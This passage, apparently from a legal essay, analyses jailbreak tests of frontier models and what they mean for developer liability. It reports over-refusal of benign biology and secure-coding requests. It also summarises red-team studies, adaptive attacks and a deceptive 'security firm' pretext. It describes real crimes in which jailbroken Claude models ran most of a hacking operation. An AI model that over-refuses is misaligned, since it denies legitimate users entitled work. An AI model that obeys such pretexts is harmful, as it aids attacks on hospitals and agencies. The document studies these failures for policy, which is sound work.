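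An automated system decided whether each answer was harmful, and the team checked 600 of its decisions by hand. It wrongly counted a harmless answer as a success only 2.3% of the time, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes and a third of those in biology. If it missed answers evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been that even, because the system recognised the ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but the good results in biology still deserve less confidence than the others. The graders also didn't check the answers for accuracy, so a universal jailbreak in this study would not necessarily help someone build a weapon.

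### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to revise the jailbreak until it works. Timm and colleagues write that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but that running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They plan to add adaptive attacks later.

This is a serious omission, since a criminal who wants to attack a hospital will not give up after a fixed list of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test with a more persistent attacker. Anthropic built an AI agent that has up to 400 turns to make another model carry out short hacking tasks, and can start again when a safeguard blocks it. The agent got Claude Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the tasks, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model. The results are compatible because Anthropic's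 tasks were mostly simple and some had lawful uses, while FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most of a large set of dangerous requests. But a developer that cited only the FAR.AI result would give a jury too favourable a picture of its safeguards.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under the standard, a developer must deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types FAR.AI lists can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard does not cover adaptive attacks or other kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues say a model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails it certainly lacks state-of-the-art security.

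FAR.AI recommends several measures for meeting its standard, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, screening requests and answers separately, and testing combinations of jailbreaks, but it does not prescribe a particular classifier. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI based the standard entirely on defences that other developers already use in their products. The standard therefore comes close to a list of reasonable alternative designs, which would be very helpful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

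The list is still incomplete for a risk-utility test because it doesn't include how many harmless requests each company's safeguards block. FAR.AI used only harmful requests, so its study couldn't measure this, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Other tests and newer models

FAR.AI separately tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with its safeguards still in place. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged, so DeepSeek could hardly claim in court that it didn't know about the weakness.

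Other researchers have had more success against the leading hosted models. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but more got through than the overall averages suggested. A company's models can therefore give some harmful answers in one study even if another study found no universal jailbreaks.

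The four models in FAR.AI's comparison are no longer the newest. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes results for later ones. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these chances that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

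These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak. Even a low success rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone with a 2.9% chance each time would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. A developer can stop this by noticing repeated attempts and banning the account, so monitoring matters even when the classifier is good.

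In a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the differences between developers persist.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what layered safeguards can do when one layer fails. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of the model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused requests in one dangerous task. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later, including one whose own training made it refuse every request in that task. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused these requests, so the weakness would probably not have reached the public,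 but OpenAI would have been relying on a single layer without knowing it.

### The tests of Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic published unusually detailed results from its tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The largest test was a public competition, held with Gray Swan, that paid people for successful jailbreaks. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones with more lawful uses.

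However, participants in that competition attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, though it was protected by the same classifier and a similar system for deciding which conversations the classifier should examine. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal who used Fable 5 through software could automate an attack, so the competitions probably made the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they were.

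Anthropic's own AI agent didn't have these limits, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for the model before it. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying that some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and that the company had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

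Professional testers got further than the competitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't get it to complete a long attack reliably. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and warned against using these times to compare it with other models.

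Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The company took five days to adapt a jailbreak it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It spent roughly another five days on an adaptive attack without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware and failed, and a third company, ALICE, could not get the model to complete any of its tasks. Another tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests.

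Some news coverage simplified these results. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported that independent testing had "failed to uncover critical bypasses", which is true only if a jailbreak must be universal to count as critical. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but AISI's jailbreak for single questions took much less time. Whether the safeguards met that expectation depends on whether answers to single questions count, or only complete attacks.

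After the launch, Anthropic disputed a jailbreak claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who had posted screenshots as evidence of having "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. Only Anthropic could do that review, so in a lawsuit the other side would want its own expert to examine the same logs.

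### How long experts need

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, often with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports that experts needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. Davies (2025), who works on AISI's tests, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one.

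Part of the increase is because AISI's testers attacked the first model with a public jailbreak they already knew, but had to find a new one for the second. Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric", and the time AISI's specialists took is weak evidence of how long a novice would take.

The averages also hide large differences within a single model. AISI took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, which its developer had tried hardest to prevent, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A fraud victim and the victim of a biological attack could therefore sue over the same model with very different evidence about its safeguards. Davies found similar differences between developers, whose latest models took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to jailbreak.

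Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more intelligent models. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and differences in their scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that a smarter model will let it avoid spending money on safeguards. These findings also help plaintiffs, because they suggest that a weak safeguard usually reflects a decision about spending.

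Even so, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for the report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve.

### Harmless requests that safeguards block

Stronger safeguards usually block more harmless requests, but the measured rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas, the model refused 0.01% of them when developers connected to it directly and 0.49% in Anthropic's own app. These low rates may understate the safeguards' effect on users, because requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers usually go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and an answer from that model may not count as a refusal.

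Early data reported by SecurityWeek showed that at least 95% of sessions involved no such handover, so up to one in 20 may have included at least one. These are shares of sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests, only one of which needs to trigger a classifier. They are also averages over all users. Someone who uses the model to write marketing copy may never notice the safeguards, while someone who repairs network security might run into them every day.

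Security researchers noticed them immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding among the benign activities its classifiers are not meant to block, so this was a false positive by its own definition.

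Fable 5's classifiers also deliberately block some lawful work, such as penetration testing, and Anthropic directs the professionals who do it to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. These professionals can't use the best model for the work where it would help them most, while criminals who find a jailbreak still can.

The clearest measurements come from biology. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous requests refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. The test uses plain requests, so many models answer dangerous ones without being jailbroken.

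SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the following results for two models.

| Model and date in 2026 | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless or borderline requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97% to 99% |

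At the end of October, Opus 5.5 failed to answer nearly two-thirds of the biology questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Many of these questions are deliberately close to the dangerous ones, so ordinary biology students would go without an answer much less often. Grok 4.7 answered almost all of the acceptable questions, but also about a fifth of the dangerous requests. Neither result is obviously better under a risk-utility test, because the outcome would depend on how much harm those dangerous answers could do.

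The change in Opus 5.5 is more informative than the comparison with Grok. Within a week, the share of harmless questions it answered rose by about 19 percentage points, and it refused almost as many dangerous ones as before. SecureBio also retested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it refused 74% of dangerous requests, up from 46%, while answering about as many harmless ones. *BioTIER* likewise concludes that a model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones.

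A narrower classifier may still be easier to trick, but *BioTIER* can't measure this because it contains no jailbreaks. Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin to catch disguised requests. A developer that narrowed its own margin might see no change in its *BioTIER* score and discover the weakness only when someone attacked it.

### Computing costs and other expenses

Classifiers also need computing power. In Sharma and colleagues' study, they increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of real users' requests. In early 2025, a developer could reasonably have raised a serious objection to a safeguard that added almost a quarter to its largest running expense.

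The objection soon weakened. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system that screens every conversation with a check that takes little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. They reported that the system used about one-fortieth as much compute as having a strong classifier read everything, and blocked only 0.05% of real users' requests. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also work in two stages.

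The saving is so large because the strong classifier runs only on the conversations that a first check sends to it. Suppose that running the classifier on every conversation would cost 25 cents for every dollar the developer spends on generating answers. If the first check sends it only 4% of conversations, the classifier costs one cent per dollar, plus the small cost of the first check. A developer that rejected classifiers as too expensive in 2025 could no longer justify that decision by cost in 2026.

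Strong safeguards take development time as well as computing power. Timm and colleagues think the most robust safeguards in their study took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A large company can spread the cost of that work over millions of customers, but a start-up may have to buy its safeguards from someone else or limit what its model can do. Customers also lose some privacy. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days as a safety measure, which could be a problem for hospitals and banks with strict rules about confidential records.

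### What the measurements can prove in court

The gap between developers is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. When Grok 4.5 came out in 2026, two rivals had used layered defences for about a year, and researchers had published descriptions of how such defences work. Grok's developer would also have to explain why it hadn't found the weaknesses itself, since FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost about $58. Even if fixing them took months, the developer could have delayed the release or restricted the model in the meantime.

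The same evidence doesn't prove that the missing safeguard caused a particular injury. Suppose a criminal used Gemini 3.1 Pro to attack a hospital. If the logs contain one of the common jailbreaks on FAR.AI's list, the patients can point to two models that resisted every jailbreak in the study. But if the criminal spent weeks on an adaptive attack, FAR.AI's results are almost no help in judging whether better safeguards would have stopped it, so the patients' expert would have to try the same attack on a model with stronger defences.

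Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is strong evidence that a developer took care, but AISI's partial success within a few hours shows that results depend heavily on who does the testing. Failed attempts can't prove that a safeguard has no weakness, because the next person may try something new. In a negligence case, the developer doesn't need that proof if it hired capable testers, gave them enough time and acted on what they found.

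Courts should also check which version of a safeguard the evidence describes. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of SecureBio's dangerous requests in early October 2026 and only about 80% a month later. A developer can't use an October test to defend itself over a November attack if it weakened the classifier in between, and a plaintiff can't rely on an old test if the developer fixed the weakness before the attack. The best evidence would be a test of the version running on the day of the attack, but usually only the developer can reproduce that version of a hosted model.

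False positives are the developer's best argument against a stricter safeguard, but complaining about them in general terms shouldn't be enough. The loss they cause depends on who the customers are, so a developer would need to test the stricter classifier on its own customers' requests. The improvement in Opus 5.5 suggests that the developer should also try adjusting the classifier before rejecting it.

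## Whether a jailbreak must add real danger: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A plaintiff can lose even after proving that a stronger classifier existed and was affordable, because courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened even if the defendant had behaved properly. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, gets a paragraph that also appears in a library book, and uses it to hurt someone. The developer can argue that if its model had refused, the criminal would have gone to the library. If that is right, the victim would have been hurt anyway, even if the safeguard was easy to bypass.

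People disagree about whether every bypass of a safeguard counts as a failure. Some think it does, because the model did something the developer had decided it should refuse. Others count a bypass only if it gives the user some uplift over other available tools. Tort law leans towards the second view, because it compensates injuries and a bypass that adds nothing doesn't cause any. But a regulator who wants to prevent the first injury has to estimate the uplift in advance. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic made very different estimates for the same jailbreak.

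### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, after testers had found no universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five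 other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to a person familiar with Anthropic, cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched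 off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order entirely. Fable 5 returned the next day.

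The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that, in exchange for the lifting of controls, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to restore the licence requirement and gave no criteria for doing so. Other developers couldn't learn from his letter how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government steps in.

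### What Amazon's jailbreak added

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, calls the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

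In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

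Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the comparison. Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as giving access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is weaker, because its own list of cybersecurity activities puts developing exploits in the high-risk group that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. A short demonstration may be much less than a working attack, but the safeguard apparently failed to block something it was supposed to. Anthropic's better argument is that this failure gave nobody a new ability.

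The government has published much less. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. The AI Daily Brief, summarising Politico's reporting, says they cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as "proof". Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Officials also reportedly asked, briefly, for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no current developer could provide.

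A more reasonable worry is that the technique might have unlocked other dangerous capabilities. When researchers stop after finding a few vulnerabilities, the jailbreak may be able to do more than they have shown. Anthropic had decided that the same model without its safeguards was too dangerous to release widely. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 might present foreseeable national security risks too. An administration official similarly complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

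The critics are right about the stakes, but their argument depends on how far a jailbreak gets. A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard without reaching a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. It also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These claims are hard to reconcile with a recall, unless the National Security Agency saw something that CAISI did not.

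The critics' argument would be much more useful to someone injured through a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned the public about the unguarded model, so it could hardly tell a jury that such an attack was unforeseeable, or that the model offered criminals nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

### An export control, not a finding of fault

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The department did not find that Anthropic had been careless or that Fable 5 was defective.

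Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these rules cover users who only send prompts and receive answers, because they never see the model's parameters or source code. The department also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but its order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

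Even a lawful order of this kind would do little to help an injured patient's case, though it might help show that the developer knew about a particular jailbreak. Officials were deciding whether foreign access threatened national security and could act on a suspicion before anyone was hurt, while a patient has to prove that the developer's carelessness or a defect caused an injury. A developer also couldn't use the end of such an order to prove that its safeguards were adequate, since officials may lift one for commercial or political reasons.

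### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The draft scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor determines the level by adding up scores on four axes.

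| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
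| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever it scores on the other three axes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale: a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and one that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

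Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have had a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The score changes even though the model's output is the same.

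This fits how a court thinks about causation. The relevant date is the day of the crime. A criminal who attacked in December 2021 needed the model, even though one in 2026 could have run a free scanner instead. A developer shouldn't be able to defend itself at a trial three years after the crime by pointing to tools that didn't exist at the time.

The rule about zero scores is less convincing for a newly discovered jailbreak. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak had no capability gain and would be CJS-0, even if it had been public and worked on the first try every time. But an assessor can score only the outputs produced so far. A technique that has unlocked ten easy tasks may also unlock a hard one that nobody has tried, and an early score of zero could lead a developer to stop looking.

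*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, deals with this better. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models. The agencies would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the technique. They would also judge its depth, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although a model that completes an attack is usually much more dangerous than one that answers a question about it.

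### Who should score a jailbreak

A developer is well placed to help write such a scale because it has the logs, knows what its classifiers are supposed to block, and sees more jailbreaks than anyone else. A published scale is also better than a secret one, because outsiders can apply it and notice when a company departs from it.

But a company in a dispute about a jailbreak is likely to prefer a scale on which that jailbreak scores low. Anthropic had argued for weeks that uplift was what mattered, and then proposed a scale on which a jailbreak without uplift scores zero. Amazon's involvement in the drafting is somewhat reassuring because its researchers had reported the problem, but all the named drafters sell AI models or cloud services that run them.

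Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but object to developers grading reports about their own products. They argue that developers have a reason to understate successful jailbreaks because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. The grading rules are usually secret, and one developer may have little interest in a problem that another treats as top severity. Researchers who join the developers' paid programmes for reporting chemical and biological jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't publicly dispute a low grade.

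Some reports may never be graded. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several dangerous answers, including one about a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If someone later used that technique to hurt people, the e-mail would be valuable evidence that the company knew about the weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect jailbreak reports, score them by a common standard, tell every affected developer, and allow publication once developers have had time to fix the problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which is paid to test models and might gain from such a system, but software security has worked roughly this way since 1988.

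The most important choice in Anthropic's scale is which other tools to compare the model with. A lenient assessor could reduce almost any measured capability gain to zero by including an obscure program that only specialists can use, or a rival model that is itself very easy to jailbreak. It seems reasonable for developers to draft the four axes, as long as somebody else chooses the comparison. In a lawsuit, the company wouldn't control the comparison anyway, since the patient's expert could try the same requests on other models and the judge wouldn't be bound by the company's score.

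### Crimes committed with jailbroken models

The two best-documented cases involve Claude, partly because Anthropic publishes more about misuse than most companies do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the attackers deceived Claude by claiming it was working for a cybersecurity firm. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

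The other is the theft from Mexican government agencies. According to Gambit Security figures in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the hacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Gambit says that one person broke into nine agencies, faster than human security teams could respond. A Gambit executive told Claims Journal that the AI also produced thousands of reports, including plans for which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. If so, the AI advised the hacker as well as running commands.

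These percentages measure how much of the work Claude did, not uplift, which depends on what would have happened without Claude. The Chinese group probably had skilled hackers who could have done the same things more slowly, against fewer targets. Uplift is more likely in the case of the lone hacker who attacked nine agencies, since it is hard to imagine one person typing and checking thousands of commands by hand in the same time. But even in that case, nobody appears to have tested whether another AI tool would have done as well.

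Other reports are much less detailed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite accounts that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with fixing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate how much the models helped in either case, and a group that already makes bombs may gain little from a chatbot's advice.

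In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on biology and science tests by 33.1% on average, but reduced the scores of the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, by only 7.7%. This makes it less plausible than it once was for a developer to argue that a jailbroken model is too confused to be much use to a criminal.

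Criminals also have other tools. In February 2026 Amazon researchers reported that a small group of hackers had used widely available AI to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. A developer in court would cite such cases to argue that attackers could have used another model instead.

### If every developer can say it

The "available elsewhere" defence works well when the other source is a library book, a free scanner or a search engine, because offering those is not wrong and a model that provides the same help leaves the public no worse off. OpenAI relies partly on this argument in the Florida State University case.

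The defence is much harder to accept when the other source is another carelessly protected model. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak classifiers, and criminals use each model for 20 successful attacks a year. If one developer installed a strong classifier, 4 of its 20 attackers would give up and 16 would switch to a rival. A patient injured through that developer's model could therefore show only a 20% chance that the strong classifier would have prevented the injury, and a civil plaintiff usually has to show more than 50%. Patients injured through the other four models would have the same problem. Victims of all 100 attacks would go uncompensated, even though the criminals would have had no weakly protected model to switch to if all five developers had installed the strong classifier.

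Wisconsin's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). A fire started by the railway had joined another fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for all the damage, because otherwise each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by blaming the other. It suggested that the railway might have had a defence if the other fire had been natural or much larger, but the railway would have had to prove this.

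The comparison isn't exact, since both fires reached the property, while the rival model wasn't used in the crime. A strict judge could therefore still ask what this criminal would have done after a refusal, and dismiss the claim. But the court's reason and its exception apply just as well to models. The library book is like the natural fire. A fair rule would let a developer rely on help that was lawfully and carefully made available, but not on help that existed only because another company had also been careless. The developer should also have to prove that the alternative existed, because it can test rival models far more easily than a hospital patient can.

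A drawback of such a rule is that the court would also have to judge the rival's safeguards, possibly without the rival's internal records, to decide whether the rival's model counts. Open-weight models would cause the most trouble, because one that a company published carefully and reasonably stays available forever, and every later developer can point to it.

Most of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests were earlier Claude models. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used an ordinary Claude model at a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine". If earlier Claude models count as tools available elsewhere, Anthropic can use its past releases to excuse its next one. A developer could then raise the danger in small steps. A court should therefore leave a defendant's own models out of the comparison.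 Anthropic did not need its own models to make its case in June, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 gave the same results.

The criminal's behaviour may be the best evidence of what alternatives were available. Someone who spends days jailbreaking one model, when another would have complied at once, either doesn't know about the other or expects worse results from it. The hacker in Mexico kept returning to Claude despite its refusals. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT refused to help, the hacker lacked at least one obvious substitute, and Anthropic would find it harder to argue that Claude made no difference.

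The attacker might also have turned to a substitute that worked less well. If that tool would have let the attacker shut down one hospital instead of five, patients in the other four can still argue that the jailbroken model caused their injuries. The defence will therefore be hardest to use for the developer with the most capable model, because that model can do things no other tool can. It will become easier for that developer only when rivals catch up, and only for later attacks.

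## Whether courts or fixed standards should set the required level

In a negligence or product liability case, a jury decides after an attack whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, so the developer has to guess the jury's answer when it releases the model. A legislature or agency could instead set the required level in advance by putting a number on how well a product must resist people who try to get past its protection. American law has done this for medicine bottles since the 1970s.

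### How the law tests a medicine bottle

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 allows a federal agency to require "special packaging" for dangerous household substances, such as aspirin, turpentine and most prescription drugs. The rules in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* define this as packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open and not difficult for normal adults to use. They expressly do not require a package that no child can open.

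The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* summarises the thresholds. At least 85% of the children in a test must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. At least 90% of adults must be able to open it within five minutes and then, if it is reclosable, open and properly close a second one within one minute.

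The children are about three and a half to just over four years old. They sit in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school, and a tester asks them to open identical packages. They may talk, watch each other and bang the package on the floor. After five minutes the tester opens another package in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester then tells the children they may use their teeth, and they try for five more minutes.

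The first panel has 50 children. The package passes if no more than 3 of them open it in the first five minutes and no more than 5 in the full ten. It fails if 11 open it in the first five minutes or 15 in the full ten. Otherwise, the testers add 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. With 200 children, the limits are 30 openings in five minutes and 40 in ten, which match the 15% and 20% thresholds. The first panel's limits are stricter so that a bad package seldom passes by luck. If 15% of all children could open a package within five minutes, it would have only about a 5% chance of meeting the first panel's five-minute limit.

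The adult panel has 100 people aged 50 to 70. Anyone who can't open the package in the first five minutes tries two ordinary packages, and the testers replace anyone who can't open and close those either. The result therefore measures the difficulty that the child-resistant design adds.

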